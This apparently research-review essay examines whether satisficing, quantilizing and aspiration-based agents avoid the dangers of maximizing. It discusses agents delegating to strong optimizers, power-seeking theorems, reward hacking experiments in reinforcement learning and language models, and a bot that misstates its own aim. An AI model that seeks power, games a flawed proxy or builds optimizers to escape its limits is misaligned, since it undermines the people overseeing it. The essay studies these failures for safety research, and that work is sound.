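- **Deviation from a default policy:** the score is poor if people rarely do this. With a default probability of one in a million and the guess of 1/3 that Dima and colleagues suggest, the plan scores 12.7, compared with −0.59 for crossing the neighbours' lawns.

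A strict minimizer of any of the first four would therefore have a reason to delegate. Delegation is a particularly serious extremal solution because it brings back ordinary maximization. The robot's own selection could be weak. Choosing one of sixteen equally likely commands takes only four bits of selection, but the command may start a system that applies hundreds.

Quantilizers handle this better than satisficers if people rarely build strong optimizers, because a quantilizer chooses that plan at most 1/q times as often as people do, however well it scores. Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer is not indifferent between building a strong optimizer and following an ordinary plan. Suppose people would build one in 1 of every 10,000 errands, and that this plan has the lowest safety score of all. A quantilizer would then choose it with a probability of at most 1/(10,000q) per errand.

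| Rule | Highest chance per errand | Highest chance over 1,000 errands |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the base distribution | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Lowest tenth | 0.1% | 63% |
| Softmin, η = 5 | 1.5% | nearly 100% |
| Lowest thousandth | 10% | nearly 100% |
| Strict minimization | 100% | 100% |

The second column matters more for delegation than for a trampled flowerbed, because a system that keeps running has to be started only once.

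The answer also depends on what share of the plans that accomplish the task involve building an optimizer. Suppose one plan in a million under the base distribution achieves some very ambitious aspiration, and half of those do it by building a strong optimizer. An agent that samples until it finds an acceptable plan will build a strong optimizer half the time, although such plans are very rare in the base distribution. This is no concern for the apples, but for tasks that people can't do themselves, building an optimizer may well be the most common way to succeed. The base distribution also changes with people's behavior. If they routinely give their own errands to AI systems, a robot that learns from them will treat delegation as normal.

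A direct ban on creating optimizers would be hard to define, though it seems simpler. A thermostat optimizes the temperature of a room, and taking the top result from a search engine is a small act of maximization. The ban has to allow these and forbid a system that will do anything to make ten apples arrive, with no obvious line between them. It should also cover optimizers that arise as a side effect of a plan. The ban could count the optimization done by everything the agent sets in motion as the agent's own, but this requires a measure of optimization that works on systems the agent has not yet built. Armstrong says in the comments on the 2011 post that coding such a rule is "very tricky".

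One of the SatisfIA project's working hypotheses is that designers must write the decision algorithm by hand and not let it emerge from training, which makes it harder for the agent to drift into maximizing. But when the team introduced the project, it noted that an agent might "outsource" maximization, and that a rule against causing other agents to maximize was beyond the project's scope at the time.

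### Do non-maximizing agents still seek power?

Even an agent that never builds an optimizer might gather power itself. Many researchers expect this of maximizers, because money, access and continued operation help with almost any goal. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this argument does not depend on the agent being a maximizer.

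Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left, where a ghost kills it, or right, where it survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. The ghost has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so a maximizer survives in four cases and dies in two. A minimizer also survives in four and dies in two.

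A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is a milder case, because death is never more likely than survival. In the two orders where the ghost is worth 0, the satisficer always stays alive. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit are both worth at least 3, so it is equally likely to live or die.

The general theorem applies to retargetable decision rules. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, where the agent can reach those in B only by staying alive or gaining power. A rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever its settings lead it to prefer A, swapping some of their values makes it prefer B. If n different swaps do this and always produce different settings, then among the rearrangements of any given settings, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, n is enormous because leaving the first room opens up vastly more screens.

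The paper proves the property for maximizers, minimizers, softmin, best-of-k sampling, satisficers, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner's later summary, emphasizes that the results depend on how easy a decision rule is to redirect, not on whether it is optimal.

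The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- **B contains copies of A.** Having more options is not enough. Suppose the player can choose the ghost for certain, or one of two lotteries that give the two fruits with probabilities of 30% and 70%. With values of 10, 9 and 0, the ghost is the best choice in four of the six orders, although there are two lotteries and only one ghost.
- **Every rearrangement of the values is a possible setting.** Designers tend to write simple, natural objectives, and the theorem doesn't say that most of those lead to power-seeking.
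- **The rule responds to the values.** A rule that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable. Nor does the theorem cover a quantilizer whose base distribution comes from human behaviour.

Turner and Tadepalli state that they have not proved that people will build power-seeking AI. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that their theorem and similar ones fall short of what the case for existential risk needs. Showing that a result holds for most possible goals is not enough to predict the particular goals an AI system will have.

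Heitzig accepts that the argument covers maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers, but does not accept that it covers every rule based on expected utility. Heitzig had seen no formal proof of the broader claim and suspected that it tacitly assumes the agent chooses uniformly at random. If so, the argument would not apply to the SatisfIA agent, which selects plans by explicit safety criteria.

The suspicion is wrong, because the paper does contain a proof, and it covers rules as far from uniform choice as strict maximization. Heitzig's conclusion can still be right for another reason. A safety score that measures power depends on what a plan does, not on how much anyone values its outcome. If designers change the task from apples to oranges, the plan that seizes control of the market still scores badly. A fixed score therefore makes the agent harder to redirect towards power, somewhat like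 the rule that always chooses the ghost.

The argument applies again if we treat the score as a setting. The theorem then covers rearrangements of the single objective that a strict minimizer maximizes. Suppose ten plans each bring ten apples. One is an ordinary trip, and the other nine first gain control of something, such as the market's ordering system. One plan scores 0 and nine score 1.

| Rule | Chance of gaining control, averaged over every way of assigning the scores | Chance when the ordinary trip has the 0 |
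|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 90% | 90% |
| Softmin, η = 5 | 90% | 5.7% |
| Absolute cap of 0.5 | 90% | 0% |
| Strict minimization | 90% | 0% |

The theorem describes the first column, and Heitzig's reply describes the second. Explicit criteria escape the result only to the extent that designers know which plans gain power and score them accordingly. A generic score written for other dangers may do little better than a random assignment.

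Heitzig would score power directly. Counting the states the agent can reach may be intractable, so the SatisfIA team has looked at approximations that the agent can compute step by step. An approximation has to be right about all nine plans that gain control. If it mistakenly gives one of them a score of −0.1, an agent that strictly minimizes the score always picks that plan, and an agent that uses softmin with η = 5 gains control 62% of the time. The more ways there are to gain power, the more likely the approximation is to be wrong about at least one of them.

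## What have experiments on trained agents and language models found?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether secondary safety criteria turn non-maximizing agents back into maximizers, though one would be fairly simple. Researchers would give one non-maximizing agent an aspiration and a slightly flawed safety score, then have it choose among acceptable plans by strictly minimizing the score, by softmin, or at random from those below a threshold. They would use a separate measure that the agent never sees to compare the harm under each rule. Existing studies test parts of the question, mostly by varying how hard a system optimizes its main reward.

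The SatisfIA team would be the obvious group to run the test. Dima and colleagues advise against strict minimization, but the numerical experiments in their paper instead measure how many candidate policies the algorithm has to try before it can work with a given aspiration. In random environments, this number grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities in the aspiration. The SatisfIA website lists simulations in gridworlds (small grid-shaped test environments) among the team's methods but gives no results. The team's calculations with apples and its two simulations of flawed proxies show what can happen in a toy model, but none involves a trained agent with a safety criterion.

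### Agents that learn to meet an aspiration

In *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, Dumas and Heitzig (2023) trained agents to reach a given expected return instead of the highest one. They adapted Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much return to expect from each action. They gave none of their agents a safety criterion but suggest adding one later, for example by having agents choose more human-like actions.

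Their simplest agent aimed for a value a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest to the highest available at each step. Its return rose linearly with this fraction in a repeated choice between slot machines, but the relationship looked quadratic in a boat-racing gridworld. Designers therefore can't tell from the fraction alone how close the agent comes to maximizing.

A more ambitious agent learned to use the rescaling rule from the ten-apple errand, which keeps the aspiration at the same relative height as the agent moves from state to state. Early in training, the agent underestimated the reward from later steps, so its target looked hard to reach. It started every episode with maximizing actions and overshot. Later in training, it compensated by avoiding reward towards the end of the episode. This resembles the apple harvester that minimizes SEA, which picks six apples a day and then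 idles, but this agent had no safety score.

A simpler rule, which subtracts the reward the agent has already received from its target, was more stable. Rescaling matched it in two of the three environments when Dumas and Heitzig learned the lower and upper bounds separately and trained for a million steps instead of 100,000.

They attribute the difficulty to the fact that a rescaling agent has to know how good each action is, while a maximizer only has to know which action is best. This matters for secondary criteria because the agent can choose any candidate and still meet its aspiration only if its feasibility intervals are correct. A trained agent with wrong intervals could act in extreme ways regardless of how its safety score ranks the actions. However, the experiment is evidence only about the primary goal, so it doesn't show what a secondary criterion would do once the intervals are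 right.

Heitzig and Potham tested a soft choice rule on a robot whose primary objective is a measure of human power. In all five training runs in a small gridworld, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way, without guessing what the person wanted. Heitzig and Potham set the parameter that controls the softness to 5 "to avoid over-optimization", but success at one setting can't show whether the softness mattered. Five successes in five runs are also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 45%. Their 2026 follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, leaves empirical validation to a companion paper.

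### How often does optimizing a proxy backfire?

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest evidence on Goodhart effects in reinforcement learning. The researchers generated many small environments, including gridworlds, random transition tables and branching trees. In each one, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at varying distances from it. An agent then optimized each proxy under increasing pressure, which the researchers controlled with either the temperature of a softmax rule or a bonus for randomness.

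In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization got stronger. That figure depends on which proxies were tested, and some were close copies of the true reward, so it isn't an estimate of how often a generic safety score would fail.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops with the polytope of expected visits, a flat-faced solid whose points represent policies. The proxy and true rewards are directions in this space, and if the angle between them is zero, they rank all policies the same way. While the policy is inside the solid and the angle is below 90°, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further face.

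This suggests a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Designers stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. With a bound of 30°, they stop when the gain falls below half the steepest possible rate. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule guarantees no drop only if the true angle is within the bound.

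The agents in this study optimized a primary reward. The geometry should also apply to any safety score that adds up penalties over an episode, because such a score is a direction in the same space. But an aspiration restricts the agent to a slice of the solid, where the angle can be very different.

Suppose true harm rises by 3 points for each trip the robot makes and by 1 point for each shortcut across a lawn. The safety score also rises by 3 points per trip, but it falls by 1 point per shortcut because shortcuts save time. If we draw trips and shortcuts as perpendicular axes, the angle between score and harm is only 37°, and across errands in general a lower score usually means less harm. But if the aspiration fixes the number of trips, only the shortcuts can vary among acceptable plans, so a lower score always means more harm. Designers would therefore have to measure the angle among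 acceptable plans to use the stopping rule on a secondary criterion.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also shows that a proxy's reliability depends on the behavior used to check it. The paper defines a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking as an optimized policy earning less true reward than the base policy. In its traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally, but a policy that optimizes average speed earns a lower true reward than typical human driving. Average speed is the primary objective here, but a disruption score that designers had checked only on ordinary errands could fail in the same way.

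Experiments on side-effect penalties are more relevant to the question because the penalty is itself a safety score. In the sushi simulations by Krakovna and colleagues, some trained agents removed the dish, so training can produce at least one of the extreme solutions that the formulas predict. However, the agents' objective combined the task reward and the penalty in a single sum. The simulations compared only different penalties, so they do not show whether agents using softmin or a threshold would have left the dish alone.

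### Tuning how hard to select among answers

Language models make it easy to vary optimization pressure, because one can sample many answers and choose among them by score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compared best-of-n sampling, which always picks the highest-scoring answer, with a soft version. The soft version is a softmin over the negated scores of the n sampled answers, with λ as the inverse temperature.

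The controlled experiment used 60,000 generated answers to one summarization prompt. The proxy agreed with the true reward except among the answers with the highest proxy scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. When this range covered the top 5%, the soft rule with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. With 50 samples, at least one falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time, and best-of-n then picks an answer from the range where the proxy is wrong.

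A more realistic experiment used small reward models as proxies, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference judgments from a larger reward model that also served as the true reward. In some runs, Khalaf and colleagues added errors to a quarter of the training labels. When the true reward rose and then fell as selection became stricter, a tuned λ stopped at the peak. When the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

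Finding the best λ requires true-reward scores for a sample of answers. For the soft rule, the best setting is where the proxy and the true reward have zero covariance among the answers the rule selects. As long as answers with higher proxy scores also tend to have higher true reward, selecting harder improves the results. The same calculation works for a safety score. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, one secretly dangerous and 100 openly dangerous, the covariance between score and harm is zero at η = 4.6, the safest setting. Designers could find that setting without knowing how many plans of each kind exist, but they would need a trusted measure of harm, such as careful human review, and enough reviewed plans to include the rare bad ones.

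Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stricter, which would make the search easier. The theorem holds if the true reward has a single peak as the proxy score rises, but not in general. Suppose an answer's true reward is 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward under best-of-n is 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 50 and rises to 0.63 at n = 1,000. Designers who test a few settings therefore can't assume the trend will continue beyond them.

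Both experiments optimized the primary reward. The mathematics of selection doesn't depend on what the score stands for, so tuning should also help when the score is a secondary criterion. The size of the benefit may differ, because it depends on the errors in the score among the highest-scoring options.

### Choosing among answers that pass a safety filter

The closest published experiment to the missing test is in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026). Like an agent with an aspiration, the method it studies has two stages: it discards every answer that a safety model rejects, then picks the remaining answer that a reward model rates highest for quality. However, safety is the constraint here instead of the secondary criterion.

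One experiment used 714 test prompts from three collections designed to elicit harmful answers, and sampled 256 answers to each from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Three rules then chose among the answers that a filter called Llama Guard rated safe with at least 95% confidence: a random draw, the highest reward, and a softened choice penalized for concentrating on a few answers. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was unsafe.

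Wachi and colleagues ran the comparison with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, on the same answers and with the same filter:

| Share of chosen answers that were unsafe | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Only one answer sampled | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Highest reward among 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| – because no safe answer passed the filter | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| – because an unsafe answer outscored every safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

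(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Strict optimization within the acceptable set made unsafe answers about one and a half times as common with Beaver but less common with Skywork. The filter accepted the same unsafe answers in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the second criterion ranks them.

The softened rule also gave mixed results. With Beaver, its rate of unsafe choices was closer to that of a random draw than strict selection's was. With Skywork, 8.7% of its choices were unsafe, compared with 6.8% under strict selection. Softening reduced the damage from a bad second criterion but lost some of the benefit of a good one, as the theory predicts.

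The increase with Beaver is modest, given that best-of-256 can make an answer up to 256 times as likely as a single random draw does. Wachi and colleagues show a much worse case in a toy problem where 39% of options are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. The reward model's errors are five times as large for the unsafe options as for the safe ones. A random choice among the options that pass is unsafe about 2.5% of the time, but when the system picks the option with the highest reward among 8,192, the choice is unsafe 99.96% of the time. The filter's average error hardly matters here, because a large enough search will find the few mistakes that score best.

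They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on the number of options. Let κ be the unsafe share of the options that pass, and let C be the average factor by which the rule makes its chosen options likelier than a random draw would. The chance of an unsafe choice differs from κ by at most √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)). If κ is 9.1% and C is 2, the chance can be at most 38%. Quantilizing gives a tighter limit for the same C. A draw from the better-scoring half also has a C of 2, but it makes no option more than twice as likely, so the chance is at most 18%. The quantity C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence from the random draw. Khalaf and colleagues cite Laidlaw and colleagues among those who use this divergence to restrain training on a flawed reward.

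The experiment supports the central claim about secondary criteria, that a constraint most options easily satisfy doesn't make it safe to optimize something else among them. It is harder to judge whether a secondary safety score would behave more like Beaver or Skywork. A quality score can favour an unsafe answer for doing what a harmful prompt asked, whereas a safety score is at least meant to favour safe options. But disordering potential is a safety score, and in the household example the plan that locked a resident out had the lowest disordering potential.

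Wachi and colleagues' setting also differs from a planning agent's, because they sampled answers independently and filtered them once. They warn that a system which repeatedly steers its search towards high scores might amplify the filter's errors more, but they did not test this.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also sets thresholds on secondary criteria. Its method, SITAlign, optimizes a primary objective while a language model writes its answer and only requires the other criteria to reach acceptable levels. This too is the reverse of the SatisfIA design. The paper reports experiments with several combinations of criteria, but it leaves open whether thresholds reduce over-optimization and offers no evidence that they do.

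### Language models told to keep quantities in balance

An agent could also receive its aspiration as a written instruction, with no algorithm to enforce it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, handle such goals. Each model managed one or two numbers by text for 100 steps, with ten trials per benchmark.

The models mostly succeeded at keeping a single quantity near a target despite random disturbances. With two independent targets, both models often pushed one quantity far beyond its target and neglected the other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini raised its intake of one quantity by five units at almost every step from step 31. By step 99 it was taking 325 units at a time, and it ended nearly 11,000 units above the target.

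In another benchmark, the models had to allocate up to ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, so an even split was best. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 to the end it gave all ten to the same goal. A hint to balance the goals helped considerably, but in one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini was giving everything to one goal by step 6.

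These failures are probably not Goodhart effects, although they look like maximization. The models saw a reward after each step, and in the benchmarks with targets the reward fell when they overshot, so a model optimizing its reward would have stopped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models learned to maximize by default and that they tend to imitate their own recent actions. The steady increases of five units look more like the models were continuing a pattern than searching for a higher score.

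The study doesn't show how common the problem is among current systems, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples of failures rather than total scores, and both models date from 2024. The quantities were also primary goals, with no safety criterion to choose among acceptable actions. The result that best applies to secondary safety criteria is that these models had much more trouble with two simultaneous goals than with one. A household robot that runs on a language model and is told to bring ten apples while disturbing as little as possible would have two goals. It might lose track of either one over a long errand, even if the safety score were perfect.

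## Does any design avoid optimizing something?

In a trivial sense, every design optimizes something. For any program P that returns an output P(x) for each input x, we can define a function f(x, y) that equals 1 if y = P(x) and 0 otherwise. The program's output always maximizes f. For example, a robot that walks to the market every morning, regardless of its instructions, maximizes a function that is highest when it walks to the market. Even a robot that picks plans at random with fixed probabilities maximizes a function that penalizes any departure from those probabilities.

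Heitzig gives this construction in the discussion below *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (Heitzig, last updated in 2024) and points out that the function is derived from the program. Nobody can write f down without already knowing what the program does, so f doesn't help predict the program's behavior.

A more serious argument is that any sensible agent must have a utility function. One reader of the post argues that if an agent never accepts a circle of trades that leaves it poorer, a utility function can describe its preferences, so the useful question is which function it maximizes. Heitzig replies that preferences can violate the usual axioms without causing such losses, because an agent need not act on every preference it has.

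The ten-apple errand is an example of such a violation. The robot aims to bring exactly ten apples on average, so it accepts a gamble that brings twelve apples five times in six and none otherwise, but it rejects a guaranteed twelve and a guaranteed zero. A gamble's expected utility can't exceed the utility of its best outcome, so the robot isn't maximizing the expected value of any utility function over numbers of apples. One can still write a function of whole policies that it maximizes.

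### Maximizing as a procedure

The SatisfIA team defines a maximizer by what it does internally. Its decision algorithm takes an objective function, searches for an action that at least approximately maximizes predicted value, and outputs that action. The team notes in a footnote that if the definition didn't require an actual search, every agent would trivially be a maximizer.

Suppose an engineer uses a powerful planner to find the least disruptive acceptable plan for each of 10,000 household situations, and stores the answers in a table. The robot only looks up its situation and carries out the stored plan. It has no objective function and does no search, so under this definition it isn't a maximizer. But in all 10,000 situations it does what the planner would have done, including locking the family out if the planner scored that plan as least disruptive.

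In the discussion of the lab's agenda, Heitzig describes the danger more broadly, as behaviour that the agent "or its learning algorithm" chooses by maximizing an objective. This covers the table, because a maximizer produced it, and a neural network trained to maximize reward, even if the network does no search when it runs. The SatisfIA team's requirement that designers write the decision algorithm by hand is also meant to guard against this danger.

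The table and the planner still differ when circumstances change. Suppose a new delivery service does damage that the disruption score misses, so its plans score zero. The planner switches to the new service immediately, while the robot with the table behaves as before until someone recalculates the entries. We can therefore test for maximizing by changing the scores or the available plans and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. The robot that walks to the market every morning fails this test for any objective, which is a better reason not to call it a maximizer than the fact that its code contains no formula.

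### Optimization inside the designs

The aspiration algorithm of Dima and colleagues itself optimizes repeatedly. It requires reference policies whose expected totals surround the aspiration. For a single quantity, these are the policies that minimize and maximize it. For several quantities, the algorithm picks a direction, such as more oranges for less money, and works backwards from the end of the episode. In every state it chooses the action whose expected total points most nearly in that direction, which is an argmax.

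The algorithm then solves several small linear programs at each step. For each candidate action, these find the largest copy of the aspiration set that fits within what the action can achieve, and the shortest shift that makes it fit. A final linear program gives the freely chosen candidate as much probability as the aspiration allows.

These calculations mostly supply reference points, and Heitzig thinks it matters whether a system acts on an optimum or only computes it. Asking for the cheapest flight may be safe if the system doesn't immediately book the result, which could be a one-propeller plane that the passenger has to fly. However, the reference policies do have some influence on the robot's behaviour, because the action that a reference policy recommends is always eligible as a counterweight to the freely chosen one. The robot may therefore carry out a step of a maximizing policy.

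If an aspiration is set at the limit of what is possible, the robot has to maximize. For example, if the household insists on the highest feasible probability of getting its apples, only policies that maximize that probability are acceptable. Heitzig says that an allowable aspiration must therefore include a desired probability of success sufficiently below 100%, so that optimization doesn't return "through the backdoor".

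The lab's agenda also contains a much stricter rule, that agents should never attempt to optimize their behaviour with regard to any metric. Heitzig defines optimizing as aiming to find an exact or approximate, local or global, maximum or minimum of a given function. The probability of the freely chosen candidate is such a function, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid the aspiration algorithm. Heitzig presents the rule as a rough guide and doesn't try to formalize it.

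The alternatives to strict minimization also optimize something. Softmin minimizes the expected score plus a penalty for leaving the base distribution, and a quantilizer minimizes the expected score under a cap on each plan's probability. Heitzig says that quantilizers optimize. Even a uniform draw from the acceptable plans maximizes entropy over those plans.

An agent that picks at random among the plans that pass a fixed threshold doesn't search for the best score, but someone has to set the threshold. Designers who choose it by minimizing estimated harm are optimizing too, but only over a single number and usually before the robot starts work. Picking the best of 100 thresholds takes at most 6.6 bits of selection, and no threshold singles out a strange plan unless almost no other plan passes.

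### Functions of the world and functions of the policy

The SatisfIA team's working rule is less strict. It forbids maximizing functions of the state or history of the world, but allows optimizing functions that also depend on the agent's own choice probabilities, such as entropy and free energy (the penalized score that softmin minimizes).

Applied to strict minimization of the main safety criteria, the rule gives these results:

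| Criterion | What the score depends on | Does the rule allow strict minimization? |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | The state of the world, compared with a baseline | No |
| Plan length | The history, which includes the agent's actions | No |
| Disordering potential | The state | No |
| Power, as the number of reachable states | The state | No |
| Variance | The probabilities of different histories | Yes on paper, but not in effect |
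| Deviation from a default policy | The agent's choice probabilities | Yes, unless a fixed guess replaces them |

Disordering potential is an odd case because computing it requires maximizing an entropy. The rule permits this maximization, and the agent never has to carry out the entropy-maximizing policy. But the computation gives each state a number, and the rule forbids strictly minimizing that number.

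A policy that minimizes variance also minimizes the expected value of some function of the history, although variance appears to be allowed because no single history has one. If the aspiration is exactly ten apples on average, every acceptable policy has the same mean, so the variance is the average of (total − 10)². If the aspiration is an interval from 9 to 11 and the lowest-variance policy has a mean of c, that policy also has the lowest average of (total − c)² among all acceptable policies, because for any other policy that average is at least that policy's own variance. The robot that locks the cupboard is optimal whether we describe it as minimizing variance or as minimizing the expected squared distance from c.

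The reverse happens with deviation from a default policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the agent's real choice probabilities, so the rule allows the agent to minimize it. If the agent replaces those probabilities with a fixed guess such as 1/3, the score depends only on which actions it takes in which states, and the rule forbids minimizing it. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the agent crossed the neighbours' lawns on 60% of its trips when it used the real probabilities and on every trip when it used the guess.

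A larger problem is that a designer can satisfy the rule with a tiny change. Instead of minimizing disruption, the robot could minimize disruption minus 0.01 times the entropy of its choice. The rule allows this because the quantity depends on the robot's probabilities, but minimizing it is the same as using softmin with a β of 100. When the road is closed, stripping the tree scores 0.4 and breaking into a shop scores 0.7, so the robot strips the tree with a probability of more than 99.9999999999%. To exclude this, the rule would have to specify how much weight the entropy gets, which determines how soft the choice is.

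### Is satisficing just maximizing with search costs?

Some economists treat satisficing as maximization by someone who also counts the time and effort of looking for options. Suppose the safety scores of plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with lower scores being safer, and considering one more plan carries a penalty of 0.005 on the same scale. If the best plan so far scores k, another plan beats it with probability k, by k/2 on average, so the expected improvement from looking again is k²/2. The robot should stop once this is no greater than the penalty, which means once k is 0.1 or less. A robot that accepts the first plan scoring 0.1 or less behaves the same way.

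This would work for any threshold, because each one is optimal for some search cost. A threshold of 0.2, for example, is optimal for a cost of 0.02. Like the function f, the cost may describe the behaviour without helping to produce it.

Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the term "satisficing", thought that people usually lack the information to weigh the benefit of further search against the time and effort it takes. Instead, they have an aspiration level, which rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not.

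The three designs behave differently when conditions change. If a closed road adds 0.4 to every plan's score, a robot that minimizes score plus search cost recalculates and accepts plans scoring up to 0.5. Simon's searcher lowers its standards after some failures and probably ends up accepting similar plans. A robot with a fixed threshold of 0.1 finds no acceptable plan and leaves the task undone. The fixed threshold is safer in that the agent can't loosen it to accept a worse plan, but it also makes the agent refuse harmless detours.

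### Choice rules without argmax

Higher-order game theory, which Hedges covers in a doctoral thesis, offers a way to describe agents without assuming that they maximize. Argmax is a function that takes a task, which assigns a payoff to each option, and returns the options with the highest payoff. One can replace it with a different function, which might return:

- every option at least as good as some reference option
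- every option within a fixed margin of the best
- every option at least as good as the average
- the same options whatever the payoffs.

The first of these covers a cap based on an ordinary trip to the market, and the last describes a lookup table for a single situation.

Some of these rules can't be rewritten as maximizing a fixed function of the payoff. Suppose the robot accepts every plan whose safety score is at or below the average. With scores of 0, 0.4 and 1, the average is 0.47, so the robot accepts the first two plans and treats them as equally good. Without the third plan, the average is 0.2 and the robot accepts only the first. No fixed ranking makes 0 and 0.4 equal in one case and unequal in the other.

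Such a rule avoids maximization but lets irrelevant plans affect the choice. A very bad plan that the robot would never carry out can make a moderately bad one acceptable, as the plan to flood the street did for the relative cap. Avoiding argmax is therefore possible, but it isn't automatically safer.

These rules also return a set of options, so something still has to pick one. The order of the steps matters too. If the robot first finds the least disruptive of all plans and then checks whether it brings ten apples, it is left with no plan, because the least disruptive one is to stay at home. If it first discards the plans that don't bring ten apples and then takes the least disruptive of the rest, it is still minimizing disruption, but over fewer plans.

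### Does the presence of optimization matter, or the amount?

One critic in the discussion of the lab's agenda thinks the focus on optimization is a mistake because any highly competent agent with goals that differ from ours is dangerous. The critic argues that a world that is 10% paperclips and otherwise full of things we don't care about is no better than one that is all paperclips. Heitzig replies that people might still survive in the world that is 10% paperclips. The critic's example assumes that the rest of that world is worthless too, which an aspiration neither causes nor prevents.

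Heitzig also distinguishes optimizing from improving. An agent that only replaces its current state with a better one can go on improving forever without approaching a maximum. Its score might rise from 0 to 1/2 to 2/3 and so on towards 1, even though scores in the thousands are possible. Another reader suspects that in practice this could amount to local optimization of a modified goal. The same reader would be annoyed if they asked a system for a flight under $500 and it returned one for $499 when an equally good one cost $400.

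The complaint is reasonable, and it suggests that some optimization is both useful and fairly safe. Picking the cheapest of 50 listed flights takes at most 5.6 bits of selection, and a person can check the chosen flight before booking. Strictly minimizing a score over the acceptable plans for the fourteen-apple week takes up to 19.9 bits, and nobody has looked at most of those plans. A limit on selection allows the first search and restricts the second, while a ban on optimization forbids both.

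### From a ban to soft maximization

Heitzig's own later work no longer follows a strict ban, since the robot that Heitzig and Potham design softly maximizes a measure of human power.

For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that the person would attain it, discounted for delay. The person's power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squares of these probabilities. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has a sum of 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and therefore zero bits.

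The robot combines different people's power into an overall measure that protects those with the least. In the 2025 version, no gain for a person who already has at least one bit of power can make up for taking away another person's last bit.

The measure depends partly on how the robot itself will behave, but it mainly rates states of the world, so the design is close to what the SatisfIA team's rule was meant to exclude. It complies with the rule's wording because it maximizes softly rather than fully. In the announcement of a talk on this work, Heitzig describes full maximization as "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, relative to the robot's world model and the definition of power used. Heitzig still proposes only soft maximization, in case the model or the definition is flawed.

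In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, each action's probability is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term human power, in bits, that the action is expected to lead to. Heitzig and Potham's gridworld test uses a β of 5, so one extra bit makes an action 32 times as likely relative to the others. If the measure overstates an action's benefit by four bits, the action's relative probability is about a million times too high. The formula has no automatic scaling to cap this ratio. Soft maximization therefore protects against small errors in the measure, but large errors can determine the choice almost as completely as they would under argmax.

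Such errors are plausible. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that assistants optimizing one person's empowerment, a related measure of control over the environment, could reduce another person's influence and reward. Heitzig and Potham's measure includes everyone, which addresses that failure. But they expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make those people's goals harder to attain. They are not sure whether this is undesirable, since by their measure it happens only when it increases people's power overall. Many people would consider it a clear failure of the proxy.

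Telling a system not to maximize doesn't seem to be enough. Heitzig runs a bot, based on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, that is instructed "to increase (not to maximize!)" human empowerment, but it frequently writes to people that it tries to maximize empowerment. This is an anecdote about what the bot writes, and its choices might be moderate, but it is one reason Heitzig prefers a decision rule written in code.

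Heitzig and Potham also mention using human power as a constraint. The robot would optimize something else but could not let human power fall below its starting level. They warn that this may be impossible in some situations. In the comment about the bot, Heitzig proposes a similar design. The system first discards every action with more than a small probability of reducing people's combined power. It then scores the remaining actions for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and legality, combines the scores, and chooses an action with a softmax rule.

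The design resembles an agent with an aspiration and a secondary criterion, except that safety is now the constraint and the final choice depends on a broad measure of desirability. Wachi and colleagues tested this order with language models and found that a quality score could favour unsafe answers that the safety filter had missed. Heitzig's softmax should weaken this effect, by an amount that depends on its temperature and on how often the power estimate is wrong.
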